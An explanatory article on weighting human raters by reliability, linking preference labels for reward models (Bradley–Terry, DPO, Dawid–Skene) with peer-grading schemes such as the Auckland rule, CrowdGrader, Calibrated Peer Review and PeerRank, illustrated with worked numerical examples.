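# Weighting human raters by reliability: from peer grading to preference labels for reward models

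## Preference labels, peer grades and what a rater's weight does

Weighting raters by reliability means counting some people's judgments more than others' when many people judge the same kind of work. Teachers have done this with the marks that students give each other. Developers of AI systems must decide whether to do it with the people they hire to say which of two AI responses is better. In both cases nobody can observe how good a piece of work is, so a weighting method has to estimate quality from raters who differ in skill, care and standards. Usually it has to estimate those differences from the same judgments. Here, "rater" means either a grader (a student or member of the teaching staff) or an annotator (someone a company or research group hires to judge AI responses).

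### From preference labels to a reward model

A preference label records which of two responses to a prompt an annotator considers better, sometimes with the option of a tie. Many forms collect more detail. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models with human feedback, Lambert mentions an eight-point scale with no neutral middle that Anthropic used for early versions of its Claude models. Lambert adds that in practice almost everyone then reduces the answers to one chosen and one rejected response.

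A reward model learns from these pairs to give any response a score, and the score then guides the training of the AI system. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number. The link between scores and labels is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses to the same prompt, then

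P(rater prefers A) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, as Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

Training looks for the scores that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product of all the probabilities into a sum, and a change of sign turns the maximum into a minimum, so each pair contributes

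loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This expression does not include who gave the label, so an annotator who reads both responses closely counts the same as one who clicks at random. Each label moves the scores in proportion to 1 − σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), the probability that the current scores give to the opposite choice. If the better response already scores 2 points higher, this factor is 0.12 for a correct label and 0.88 for a mistaken one, so the mistaken label moves the scores about seven times as much.

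Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, make the same complaint about direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the AI system on preference labels without a separate reward model. They say that a pair on which five annotators split three to two counts as much as a pair on which all five agree. This is true if the five votes are merged into one label before training. If each vote is a separate training example, a three-to-two split pulls the lead towards a suitably modest log(3/2), or about 0.4, regardless of which three annotators were in the majority.

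### Peer grading

In peer grading, students mark each other's work. It became a research problem for statisticians when online courses began to enrol tens of thousands of students, far more than any teaching staff could grade by hand. In *Methods for Ordinal Peer Grading*, Raman and Joachims (2014) explain that peer grading is attractive because the number of graders grows with the class. They add that students have no training as graders and use different scales, since a student's idea of a B+ may depend on their university. Each peer grader has also submitted work of the same kind, which others grade in the same round. A hired annotator has written none of the responses, so a scheme that uses the grader's own submission cannot be used there.

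### Weights for scores and weights for votes

Classroom graders mostly give scores. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, who analysed grades from the online course company Coursera, treat each score as a sum. It consists of the true score of the submission, which nobody observes, plus the grader's bias, a constant tendency to score high or low, plus random noise. A grader's reliability is the inverse of the variance of that noise. Someone who knew every grader's bias and reliability would subtract the bias and then average, with the reliabilities as weights:

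estimate = sum of [reliability × (score − bias)] / sum of reliabilities.

Weighting each corrected score by its grader's reliability, the inverse of the grader's noise variance, gives the weighted average with the smallest error variance. Suppose two graders' noise has standard deviations of 5 and 10 points. Their reliabilities are 1/25 and 1/100, so the first grader counts four times as much as the second. If their corrected scores are 80 and 70, the estimate is 78, with a standard error of about 4.5 points. The plain average has a standard error of 5.6 points, which is worse than the 5 points from using the better grader alone. Piech and colleagues also give the model a prior expectation of what a typical submission scores. This prior acts like one more grader and pulls the estimate towards that score when a submission has few or noisy grades.

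Preference labels without ties are votes between two options, and the best weight for a vote has another form. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2013) describes the classical case, in which each rater has a fixed probability p of being right, raters err independently, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each vote for A then multiplies the odds in favour of A by that rater's p/(1 − p), and each vote for B divides the odds by that rater's p/(1 − p). Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so the rule with the fewest errors, which Shmuel Nitzan and Jacob Paroush published in 1982, gives each vote the weight log(p/(1 − p)) and picks the side with the larger total. A rater who is right 50% of the time gets a weight of zero, and one below 50% gets a negative weight, so that the vote counts for the other side.

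How much weighting helps depends on how unequal the raters are. If three raters have accuracies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6, their weights are 2.20, 0.41 and 0.41. The first rater outweighs the other two together, so the weighted vote always follows that rater and is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right only 79.2% of the time, because the two weaker raters sometimes outvote the strong one when they are both wrong. If the accuracies are instead 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6, the weights are 0.85, 0.62 and 0.41. Any two of these exceed the third, so the weighted vote always matches the simple majority, and both are right 71.9% of the time. When all voters are equally accurate, the majority is already the best possible rule, as *Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) proves again for panels of AI models.

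These figures assume that the raters' accuracies are known. Berend and Kontorovich show that when p must be estimated from a track record, no rule is best for every possible set of accuracies. A rater with five right answers out of five has an estimated accuracy of 1 and therefore an infinite log-odds weight. For short records they analyse a safer weight, the estimated accuracy minus one half, but it gives excellent raters too little influence. Under this rule, five raters at 0.6 have a combined weight of 0.50 and outvote one rater at 0.99, whose weight is 0.49, while log-odds weights favour the 0.99 rater by 4.6 to 2.0. The formula also assumes that raters are independent, which Berend and Kontorovich call the only truly restrictive assumption. If two annotators learned the same misconception in the same training session, the formula wrongly counts their agreement as two separate pieces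 of evidence.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Most later methods for estimating raters' accuracy without an answer key descend from Dawid and Skene's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979). The paper deals with cases where several doctors take a history from the same patient and write down different answers, and no record of the true answer exists.

In the model, every item has a hidden true category, and every rater has a confusion matrix. Each row of this matrix corresponds to a true category and lists the probabilities that the rater will report each possible label. The matrix distinguishes a doctor who misses a symptom from one who reports it in patients who don't have it, a difference that a single accuracy figure would hide. The model also includes the prevalence of each category, meaning how common it is across all items.

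Passonneau and Carpenter (2014), in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, work a small example. Category 1 has a prevalence of 20% and category 2 of 80%. Two raters report category 1 and a third reports category 2. When the truth is category 2, the first two raters wrongly report category 1 in 40% and 30% of cases. When the truth is category 1, the third rater misses it in only 10% of cases. Multiplying the prevalence by the probability of each report gives

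- for category 1: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975
- for category 2: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.8 = 0.0768

and so the majority's answer has a probability of only 11%. The uneven prevalence explains part of this. With both categories equally common, the majority's answer would rise to 34%, still the less likely one. If in addition each rater were equally accurate on both categories, the calculation would reduce to the log-odds vote.

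Both the confusion matrices and the true categories are unknown at the start, so expectation-maximization (EM) estimates them in turn. It begins with a rough guess at the true categories, such as the majority vote. It then estimates each rater's confusion matrix by counting how often the rater gave each label to items thought to belong to each category. Next it uses the matrices to recompute the probability of each category for each item, which usually shifts some items away from the majority's answer. It repeats these two steps until the estimates settle, a method Dawid and Skene called "slow but sure".

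The procedure can settle on a local optimum, so the starting guess matters. Passonneau and Carpenter observe that a rater who is always wrong is as informative as one who is always right, provided that most others are honest. With too many raters who are always wrong, the model cannot distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones. The procedure also needs several raters on the same item. If each item has a single label and nothing else is known about the item, there is no other judgment to check that label against.

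### What survives when scores become comparisons

The classroom model describes scores and the reward model needs comparisons, but the first leads directly to the second. Suppose a rater forms a private score for each of two responses and prefers the higher:

- private score of A = true score of A + bias + noise
- private score of B = true score of B + bias + noise

Subtract the second line from the first and the bias disappears, because the same person contributed it to both. The difference between the true scores remains, along with the difference between two noise terms. If the noise is normal and independent with standard deviation s, the probability that the rater prefers A is

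P(rater prefers A) = Φ((true score of A − true score of B) / (1.414 × s)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 1.414 is the square root of 2, which enters because two noise terms add up. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, a psychology paper of 1927, has the same factor in its simplest case.

Suppose two responses have true scores of 70 and 60, and a rater comparing them has a bias of +8 and noise of 10 points. The rater's private scores centre on 78 and 68, so the gap is still 10, and the rater chooses correctly 76% of the time, or 64% with noise of 20. A bias of −30 would give the same percentages. Bias does matter when different people score the two responses. If an unbiased rater scores the better one and the rater with the +8 bias scores the worse one, the expected gap shrinks to 2 points, and even with noise of 10 the scores come out in the right order only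 56% of the time.

After the subtraction, a rater's reliability still determines how steeply the choice probability rises with the true difference. A careful rater's probability climbs quickly from near 0 to near 1, while a careless rater's stays close to 50%. Raman and Joachims add this to the Bradley–Terry formula by giving each grader a multiplier, which makes the probability σ(reliability × (score of A − score of B)). A grader whose multiplier is near zero chooses almost at random.

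Comparisons also cancel out a rater's passing moods. Thurstone noted that a judge who looks at two handwriting samples in a generous mood will see more excellence in both. Because such moods shift both judgments together, comparisons are more accurate than the noise in single scores would suggest. In the example with noise of 10, a correlation of 0.5 between the two noise terms raises the share of correct choices from 76% to 84%.

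In the Coursera data, correcting bias brought most of the gain in accuracy. Preference labels don't need that correction, because comparisons remove bias without anyone having to estimate it. A scheme for weighting preference raters therefore has to be justified by reliability alone.

Raman and Joachims tested comparison-based methods, which use only the order of the scores each student gives, in a university class of about 170 students who graded each other's project posters and reports on a ten-point scale. Measured against the staff's final grades, most methods put 20% to 30% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 50% for random ranking. They found no evidence that discarding the numbers made the results worse. One teaching assistant's poster ranking disagreed with grades drawn from the other assistants on 47.5% of pairs. Raman and Joachims attributed this partly to the assistants'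 different scales, though the peer methods also had far more grades to work with.

Their results on reliability were more mixed. When they added ten artificial "lazy" graders who scored at random, the best methods placed all ten among the 20 least reliable poster graders, and 70% to 80% of them among the 20 least reliable report graders. Yet adding 10, 50 or 100 lazy graders usually made little difference to the final rankings. Their score-based baseline also predicted grades better with one fixed reliability for everybody than with estimated ones. Each poster had nearly 24 peer reviews on average, enough for random errors to largely average out. Preference datasets rarely have that many labels per pair, so weights could matter more there, but they are also harder to estimate.

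### Ways of putting a weight into the loss

The simplest option multiplies a label's loss by the rater's weight. A weight of 0.5 then halves the label's effect on the scores, whatever the rest of the data suggest about the pair. Raman and Joachims's steepness multiplier instead changes the predicted probability of each choice. It gives a higher probability to a low-reliability rater choosing the worse response, so that vote moves the scores less.

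*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) takes another route. Its weight w is the probability that a label passes on the true preference, and with probability 1 − w the label says the opposite. The probability of the observed label becomes

w × P(true preference matches the label) + (1 − w) × P(true preference is the opposite).

At w = 1 this is ordinary DPO. At w = 0.5 the label carries no information, and below 0.5 it counts as evidence for the other response. The weight matters most when a label contradicts what the model has learned from the others. If the label favours a response whose implicit reward is 2 lower than the other's, the gradient has size 0.88 in the plain loss and 0.23 with w = 0.8. Multiplying the plain loss by 0.8 would only reduce it to 0.70. With w = 0.8, the gradient also shrinks towards zero as the gap widens, because a mistake by the rater becomes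 the more likely explanation. This limits the effect of mistaken labels, but it also reduces the influence of a rater who is right when most others are wrong.

### Distortions that do not cancel

The subtraction removes only what a rater adds equally to both responses. A taste for long answers adds more to the longer one. Suppose, in the earlier example, that the worse response is much longer and the rater's taste adds 15 points to it. The expected gap falls from +10 to −5, and with noise of 10 the rater picks the better response only 36% of the time. Cutting the noise to 5 lowers this to 24%, because the rater then follows the taste more consistently. A habit of favouring whichever response appears first has the same effect, although random ordering spreads that error evenly.

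Thurstone saw the problem in 1927. He thought it safe to pool judges only if the group was not split by "prejudices for or against particular elements of the specimen". Lambert lists length, tone and format among the many things that a reward model combines into a single number, together with the annotator's culture and the interface. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) discuss language models that label business texts. Drawing on a formal result by Ludwig and colleagues, they warn that even labels with 95% accuracy can badly distort an estimate if the errors correlate with a variable under study. Similarly, a reward model fitted to labels with a length effect will learn that effect, and more labels of the same kind will only make it learn the effect more precisely. If most annotators share the preference, weighting them by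 agreement will favour it.

### Three measurements under one name

In the score model, a rater's reliability is defined as the inverse of the noise variance. Nobody observes the noise, so every practical scheme measures something else under the name reliability. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) cites the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff's distinction between reproducibility (agreement with other raters), accuracy (agreement with a given standard) and stability (consistency with oneself over time).

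Agreement is easy to measure wherever several people rate the same items, but raters who make the same mistakes also score well. Passonneau and Carpenter point out that two raters who always give the wrong answer to a two-way question agree perfectly. Matching an expert's answers comes closest to what most people mean by being a good rater. It requires gold items, whose answers experts have fixed in advance, and on matters of taste the expert's answer may be one more opinion. Consistency can be measured with repeated items alone, without other raters or experts. Repeated items add time and expense, and the longer session can make raters tired and careless.

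Raters can be consistent with their own earlier ratings and still disagree with each other. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports on annotators who rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Their agreement with each other on similarity of meaning was low, at 0.33 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When the same annotators saw a pair again after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order, no rating moved by more than one point. Stable personal standards that differ between people would produce this pattern, although allowing a one-point change on a five-point scale is a lenient test, and the annotators were rating similarity rather than preference.

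Consistency can also fail to distinguish a biased rater from an unbiased one. The rater with a taste for length and noise of 5 chooses the worse response 76% of the time, while the unbiased rater with noise of 10 chooses the better one 76% of the time. If shown that pair again, each would repeat their answer in about 64% of cases, so a consistency weight based on such pairs would be about the same for both. *Efficient Annotator Reliability Assessment with EffiARA* (2025) combines a rater's agreement with others and agreement with themselves into one score, with a parameter that sets the share of each, and repeats the calculation until the scores stop changing. The user has to choose that parameter, which affects how much weight goes to a rater who is consistent but often disagrees with others.

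## Classroom rules that weight graders by agreement, test results or their own grade

A teacher who wants to give some student graders more weight than others has to decide how to identify good graders. *Scaling Success* (Paul, Mantravadi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 122 studies of peer grading from 1981 to 2024 and sorted the weighting schemes into four types.

| Family | What a grader's weight depends on | Papers |
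|---|---|---|
| Consensus | Closeness to the grades that other students gave the same work | 27 |
| Reputation | Past record as a grader, marks in the course, or activity such as completed reviews | 22 |
| Calibration | Accuracy on sample submissions that the instructor has already scored | 21 |
| Back-evaluation | Ratings that authors give to the reviews they received | 11 |

All four rules have reports in their favour. On a platform called LearnEval, the correlation between peer and instructor grades rose from 0.19 to 0.72 after calibration. In another study, consensus-weighted grades matched the true grade exactly in 60.7% of cases, compared with 56.4% for teaching assistants' grades. The evidence for back-evaluation is mostly about motivation. In one course, 80% of participants felt more motivated to write useful feedback once they knew its recipients would rate it. However, an author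 who has just received a low grade has a reason to rate the review as poor.

These figures come from different courses with different baselines, so they don't show which family of rules works best. Paul and colleagues note that researchers have rarely compared the strategies with each other, and conclude that none is best in every setting. Some gains disappear outside simulations. Sajjadi, Alamgir and von Luxburg (2015), in *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures*, found no method that beat the plain mean of the peer grades.

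### Distance from the consensus

The simplest agreement weight comes from the University of Auckland. Hamer, Ma and Kwong (2005), in *A Method of Automatic Grade Calibration in Peer Assessment*, wanted to limit the damage from "rogue" graders, who give grades without regard to the quality of the work. Their rule uses three quantities:

- grade of a submission = sum of (weight × grade given) / sum of weights
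- distance of a grader = average of (grade given − current grade of the submission)²
- relative weight of a grader = average distance of all graders / distance of this grader

All graders start with the same weight, so the first grades are plain averages. The rule then measures each grader's distance from those averages, turns the distances into weights, recalculates the grades and repeats. It usually settles within four to six rounds. A grader who is very close to the consensus could get a huge weight, so Hamer and colleagues replace any relative weight above 2 with 2 + log(relative weight − 1).

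Suppose four students grade the same three essays out of 10. Students A, B and C are careful and D is erratic. The table shows two rounds of the rule, with natural logarithms in the damping step.

| | A | B | C | D | Mean | Median | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay 1 | 8 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 6.75 | 7.5 | 7.56 | 7.78 |
| Essay 2 | 5 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 6.25 | 5.5 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
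| Essay 3 | 7 | 7 | 6 | 2 | 5.50 | 6.5 | 6.54 | 6.65 |
| Weight, round 1 | 2.23 | 3.41 | 1.76 | 0.36 | | | | |
| Weight, round 2 | 4.83 | 5.02 | 3.42 | 0.27 | | | | |

In round 1, D's grades differ from the plain averages by 3.75, 2.75 and 3.5 points, which gives a distance of 11.29. The other distances are 1.79 for A, 0.79 for B and 2.29 for C, and the average of all four is 4.04. D's weight is therefore 4.04 / 11.29 = 0.36. B's relative weight is 5.1, which damping reduces to 3.41.

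B does best in round 1 partly because D has pulled the average down on essay 1 and up on essay 2, and B's grades happen to lie on the same side. In round 2 the averages are less distorted and A almost catches up. By then D has 2% of the total weight, and the grades are close to what A, B and C would give without D (8.0, 5.33 and 6.67). The plain mean is about a point off on each essay. The median, which needs no weights, is at most half a point off.

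A squared distance from the truth is a rough estimate of a grader's error variance, so the rule approximates the inverse-variance weighting described earlier. Unlike the model of Piech and colleagues, it doesn't separate bias from noise. A student who grades everything 2 points too low has a squared distance of about 4 and loses weight, even though adding 2 points would correct every grade.

The rule requires only that graders overlap in the essays they grade. Hamer and colleagues recommend that each student grade at least five essays and ideally ten. They also point out that the equations have many solutions. For example, if one grader has all the weight, the consensus is that grader's opinion, so the grader's distance from it is zero and the weights stop changing. Starting from the plain averages usually leads to a reasonable solution, but not always.

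Hamer and colleagues tested the rule only in simulations, with 100 essays and ten grades for each. The simulated rogues gave every essay the maximum, the minimum or a middle grade, or graded at random. When 40% of the class were rogues, essay marks were off by about 5% of the scale on average. At 50%, most of the rogues still had low weights. The rogues' most successful strategy was to give every essay a middle grade, since that is never very far from the consensus.

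Real courses have given less consistent results. In *Scaffolding the Grading Process for Peer Review Assignments*, Hu (2016) applied the Auckland rule to a programming course at North Carolina State University and compared the results with staff grades on a 100-point scale. The table gives the root-mean-square error.

| Assignment | Auckland rule | Plain mean |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, autumn 2015 | 5.99 | 4.85 |
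| Writing, spring 2016 | 3.82 | 4.19 |
| Open-source project, autumn 2015 | 7.53 | 9.24 |

The staff grades were also an imperfect standard. One project with failing tests received 91 from the staff and about 75 from the weighted peer grades. Hu, a teaching assistant on the course, found that the students had followed the project's grading criteria more closely than the staff had.

Hu also tried starting the rule from weights that students had earned elsewhere. For the project, starting weights from an earlier programming assignment reduced the error slightly, from 7.53 to 7.46, while weights from the writing assignments raised it to 8.05. This suggests that skill at grading articles is a poor predictor of skill at grading code, although one course is not much evidence. In the spring writing assignment, starting weights from a calibration exercise reduced the error only from 3.72 to 3.65.

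CrowdGrader, a tool from the University of California, Santa Cruz, measures agreement more carefully. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky (2013), in *CrowdGrader*, call it a reputation system, but a student's reputation in it is simply an estimate of how far that student's grades are from everyone else's. The algorithm uses the inverse-variance weights described earlier, without a correction for bias, and estimates the variances in repeated steps:

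1. Give every grader the same variance.
2. For each grade, calculate the weighted average that the submission would receive from its other graders alone.
3. Set each grader's variance to the average squared gap between the grades given and these values. Submissions on which the other graders provide a precise estimate count more.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, then calculate the final grades from everybody's input.

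Step 2 prevents graders from being compared with themselves. In the example, the Auckland rule first compares D's grade of 3 for essay 1 with 6.75, an average that D's own grade lowered. CrowdGrader compares it with 8, the average of the other three grades. Step 2 also prevents a grader with a very high weight from looking accurate merely by dominating the consensus. Like the Auckland rule, CrowdGrader needs graders to overlap on the same essays but doesn't need gold items.

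In simulations with 50 students and six reviews each, CrowdGrader was far more accurate than the plain average. The standard deviation of the error fell from 0.69 to 0.15 in one setting and from 1.21 to 0.38 in another, where true quality had a standard deviation of 1. The simulated students exactly matched the algorithm's assumption that each student's variance is the same for every submission.

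For four real assignments, de Alfaro and Shavlovsky compared peer grades, with and without weighting, to grades from an instructor or another expert on a random sample of at least 20 submissions. Weighting raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.49 in an Android course and from 0.85 to 0.87 in a Java course. In two C++ assignments it lowered the correlation, from 0.75 to 0.69 and from 0.84 to 0.80. They also tested weighting on C++ students who had worked in groups and each submitted their group's solution. Identical submissions should get identical grades, and weighting brought the grades closer together in three of four assignments.

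De Alfaro and Shavlovsky think the C++ results reflect the source of the errors. Students often could not compile a classmate's program because their computers were set up differently, and some then gave it a very low grade. Weighting helps when a grader's past errors predict future ones, but an error that depends on the combination of one computer and one program barely predicts how well the same student will grade the next submission. This explanation is plausible, but it came after the results and rests on a handful of assignments. Letting students decline a submission they could not run was a more direct remedy. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky also tried subtracting each student's estimated bias, which was not clearly better.

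### Results on essays the instructor has graded

Calibrated Peer Review judges how well students grade by comparing them with the instructor rather than with other students. Orville Chapman, a chemist at the University of California, Los Angeles, developed the system, and by 2004 more than 1,900 courses had used it. Students first write their own essay. They then rate three sample essays, of high, middling and low quality, from 1 to 10 and answer set questions about each. The instructor has already done the same, so the system can calculate how far each student's ratings are from the instructor's. Students who fail this calibration step get a second attempt. Students then review three classmates' essays and finally their own.

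As Hamer and colleagues describe one version, the results on the samples become a competency index from 1 to 6, which serves as the student's weight:

grade of an essay = sum of (index × rating) / sum of indexes.

If three students with indexes of 6, 5 and 1 rate an essay 8, 7 and 4, it receives (48 + 35 + 4) / 12 = 7.25. The plain mean is 6.33. Unlike the Auckland rule, this calculation doesn't need to be repeated, because the index doesn't depend on the grades being calculated.

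Prichard (2005), in *Writing to Learn*, used the system in two neuroscience courses with about 90 students in total. The system dropped the ratings of students who had failed the calibration and took a weighted average of the rest. The result was within half a point of the instructor's grade 75% of the time. Prichard still changed 21% of the essay grades per assignment in the introductory course and 32% in the advanced one. Prichard did not compare the results with an unweighted average, so the study cannot show how much of the accuracy came from the weights.

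Students' ratings of the sample essays differed from the target by an average of 1.04 points in one course and 1.37 in the other. For classmates' essays, these gaps fell to 0.88 and 0.93, which Prichard took as a sign that the training had worked. But the instructor alone set the target for the sample essays, while the target for classmates' essays was an average that normally included the student's own rating. Including that rating would reduce the gap even if students had learned nothing.

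The samples determined whose ratings counted, but Prichard gave 60% of a student's mark for accurate peer reviews and judged accuracy by agreement with classmates' ratings. When the system accepted a difference of up to 2 points, some students gave an 8 to essays that deserved a 9 or 10. An 8 was safer for the grader's own mark because it was within 2 points of any final rating from 6 to 10, while a 10 was close enough only if the final rating was 8 or higher.

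Calibration requires an instructor to write and grade gold items, in this case three for every assignment. It doesn't require overlap to calculate the weights. Students also have to do extra reading, and "too much work" was their most common complaint about the system. They know which essays are the test, so a high index is better evidence that they can grade well when they try than that they will make the same effort later.

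### The grader's own work and quiz results

A student who writes good essays may also be good at judging them. In PeerRank, the weight of a grader is the grade that the grader's own work receives. Those grades come from other students, whose weights depend on their own grades in turn. Walsh (2014), in *The PeerRank Method for Peer Assessment*, deals with this circularity in the same way as PageRank, the algorithm that ranks a web page by the ranks of the pages linking to it. All grades lie between 0 and 1, everyone starts with the plain average of the grades received, and each round applies

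new grade of i = (1 − α) × old grade of i + α × [sum over graders j of (grade of j × grade that j gave i)] / [sum of the graders' grades].

The constant α, between 0 and 1, mainly determines how fast the grades change. At the fixed point, where the old and new grades are equal, α cancels out and each student's grade is the average of the grades they received, weighted by the graders' own grades. These final grades are an eigenvector of the table of peer grades.

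In one of Walsh's examples, good students give 1 to each other and 0 to bad students, while bad students give 1 to everyone. If two good students and one bad student also grade their own work, the good students start at 1 and stay there. The bad student starts at 0.33, the average of two 0s and a self-assigned 1. With α close to 1, the next round gives 0.33 / 2.33 = 0.14, the one after that gives 0.07, and the grade continues towards zero.

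This basic rule gives nobody a reason to grade carefully. Walsh therefore adds a third term that raises students' own grades when the grades they give are close to the current consensus. The generalised version weights graders by their own work and also rewards them for agreement.

Walsh tested the generalised version of PeerRank on simulated classes, typically of ten students who all graded each other. When the average mark was above about 65%, the error was 4% or less, compared with mostly above 10% for plain averaging. If all students inflated or deflated their grades by up to 25%, the error stayed at 5% or below. PeerRank did worse than averaging when typical marks were below about 60% or when marks varied very widely. The simulation favoured PeerRank because it assumed the link between writing well and grading well that the method depends on. For example, a student with a mark of 72%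 had a 72% chance of grading each question correctly.

García-Martínez, Cerezo and colleagues (2024), in *Improving essay peer grading accuracy in MOOCs using personalized weights*, tried PeerRank on real grades from an online philosophy course. Of the 1,059 people who registered, 91 wrote a final essay that received three peer grades, and the instructor graded these essays too. García-Martínez and colleagues also tested two weights from the course records:

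- engagement weight = chapters completed on time / all chapters
- performance weight = average mark on the chapter quizzes

The table shows how well each result correlates with the instructor's grades. A weighted median is the grade at which the cumulative weight of the sorted grades reaches half the total.

| Weights | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.517 | 0.459 |
| Engagement | 0.629 | 0.619 |
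| Performance | 0.740 | 0.767 |
| PeerRank | 0.513 | – |
| Generalised PeerRank | 0.381 | – |

The rise from 0.459 to 0.767, which Paul and colleagues cite as a success for engagement and performance weights, came from the performance weights alone. It also starts from the median, the weakest of the unweighted methods. For the mean, the rise was from 0.517 to 0.740. Even this is surprisingly large for such mild weights. Average quiz marks ran from about 30 to 100, so hardly anyone could count more than about three times as much as anyone else. The size of the gain is uncertain because the study used only 91 essays from one course and one instructor.

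PeerRank probably failed to improve on the plain mean because it gave most graders nearly equal weight. Its weights came from the average peer grades, which clustered around 7.6 out of 10 with a standard deviation of only 0.9. The quiz marks were more spread out and came from the instructor's questions instead of classmates' opinions. The generalised version of PeerRank did worst, which suggests that its reward for agreement moved the grades away from the instructor's.

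PeerRank needs graders to overlap in the work they grade, and it needs a graded piece of work from every grader. Quiz and engagement weights need only a record of what the grader has done in the course. Quiz weights may put beginners and less prepared students at a disadvantage, because the grades they give count less from the start.

### Mistakes that most graders share

The Auckland example described A, B and C as careful and D as erratic, but the rule did not use those descriptions. Suppose instead that only D noticed that essay 1 had invented its sources, that essay 2 contained an original argument and that essay 3 had missed the question. The grades and distances would be the same, so D would again get 2% of the weight. Agreement identifies good graders only if most graders are roughly right and their mistakes are independent. Paul and colleagues say a main weakness of consensus weights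 is that they can discount a rare but correct judgment.

In that situation weighting does more harm than a plain average. Suppose three students grade the same submissions. Two have agreed to give every submission a 10, and the third honestly gives each a 7. The plain mean is 9, so the squared distances from it are 1, 1 and 4. The first round of the Auckland rule gives weights of 2, 2 and 0.5, which raises the grade to 9.67 and cuts the honest student's share of the weight from 33% to 11%. The result would be the same if the two hadn't colluded but had learned the same wrong idea of what deserves a 10. Paul and colleagues cite a study in which collusion raised peer scores by 1 to 2 points on average and by 5 to 10 in extreme cases.

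PeerRank has a similar limit. With two good students and one bad one, the bad student's grade falls to zero. With one good student and two bad ones, the bad students' grades start at 0.67 and stop at 0.5, because the bad students give full marks to themselves and each other. When bad students outnumber good ones, each bad student's final grade is the number of bad students minus the number of good ones, divided by the number of bad students. With nine bad students and one good one, it is 0.89.

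In simulations by Hamer and colleagues, conscientious graders still did better than rogues when half the class or more followed the same rogue strategy. But those rogues ignored the essays and graded by a fixed habit, so the simulations did not cover students who read the essays but overrate or underrate the same ones because they share a misconception.

Giving marks for agreement can also lead reviewers to conform. De Alfaro and Shavlovsky discuss the worry that peer review becomes a "Keynesian beauty contest", in which reviewers earn more by predicting other reviewers' opinions than by giving their own. They accept that this could hurt bold research proposals but expect little harm in homework, where one unusual grade has little effect on a student. In their experience, students were more willing than teaching assistants to reward originality.

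One proposal in the 2025 review rewards "surprisingly common" grades, meaning those that several graders give the same submission but that are unusual in the rest of the course. Graders who give every submission the same popular grade gain little. Graders who share a misconception about one submission would still earn the reward, because they agree on an unusual grade. Gold items can expose a misconception if they test for it, but they are less effective against collusion when students can tell them apart from their friends' work.

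When a submission gets three reviews, two graders who happen to make the same mistake form a majority. More graders would at least make this less likely, but *Optimizing Peer Grading* (Paul, Shah and colleagues, 2025), a review of 87 studies, found that three reviews per submission was the most common arrangement and that researchers often recommend three to five.

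## The same grading model in two courses, Coursera and Hamburg

Two research groups fitted almost the same statistical model to peer grades and came to opposite conclusions. In both versions, a grade is the true score plus bias plus noise. Piech and colleagues reduced the grading error in two Coursera courses by about a third. Sajjadi and colleagues could not improve on the plain mean in a course at the University of Hamburg, although they had more than six times as many grades from each student.

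### Three models of a Coursera grade

The Coursera data consist of 63,199 peer grades from two runs of a course on human-computer interaction, in which students designed parts of a website. About 3,600 students in each run handed in at least one of the five assignments. Before grading classmates, a student had to grade a training submission correctly. Each student then graded five random submissions per assignment, and a submission's official grade was the median of four classmates' grades. The average student handed in about two assignments and gave about nine grades over the course.

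Piech and colleagues call their basic model PG1. In the formulas below, ~ means "follows the distribution", and Normal(m, v) is a bell curve with mean m and variance v.

- true score of submission u ~ Normal(μ, 1/γ)
- bias of grader v ~ Normal(0, 1/η)
- reliability of grader v ~ Gamma(α, β)
- grade that v gives u ~ Normal(true score of u + bias of v, 1 / reliability of v)

The first three lines are priors, which describe typical submissions and graders before any particular one is examined. Reliability must be positive, so its prior is a gamma distribution, which covers only positive numbers. The Greek letters are constants that the researchers set in advance. When there are few grades, the priors pull estimates toward typical values. For example, if a student gives five grades, all 10 points above everybody else's, the model estimates a bias of somewhat less than 10. Because the model estimates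 true scores from other students' grades, a reliability in PG1 is a kind of agreement weight. Piech and colleagues also ran a version in which all graders have the same reliability, to measure the effect of bias correction alone.

PG2 adds information from earlier assignments. A student's estimated bias on one assignment had a correlation of 0.33 with the same student's bias on the next, so PG2 starts from the previous value:

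bias of v on assignment T ~ Normal(bias of v on assignment T − 1, 1/ω).

PG2 does not link a grader's reliability across assignments, because the correlation between assignments was low. Either students' care varied from week to week or five grades were too few to measure it. The marks students received were more stable, with a correlation of 0.46, but Piech and colleagues chose not to use this because they did not want a student's earlier marks to affect later ones.

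PG3 drops the separate reliability for each grader and calculates it from the grader's own work:

grade that v gives u ~ Normal(true score of u + bias of v, 1 / (θ₁ × true score of v's own submission + θ₀)).

The constants θ₁ and θ₀ are the same for the whole class. If θ₀ is zero, a student whose own work deserves 80 points is twice as reliable as one whose work deserves 40. A larger θ₀ brings this ratio closer to one. PeerRank also weights graders by their own grades, but PG3 corrects for bias as well and estimates from the data how strongly a grader's reliability depends on their own grade.

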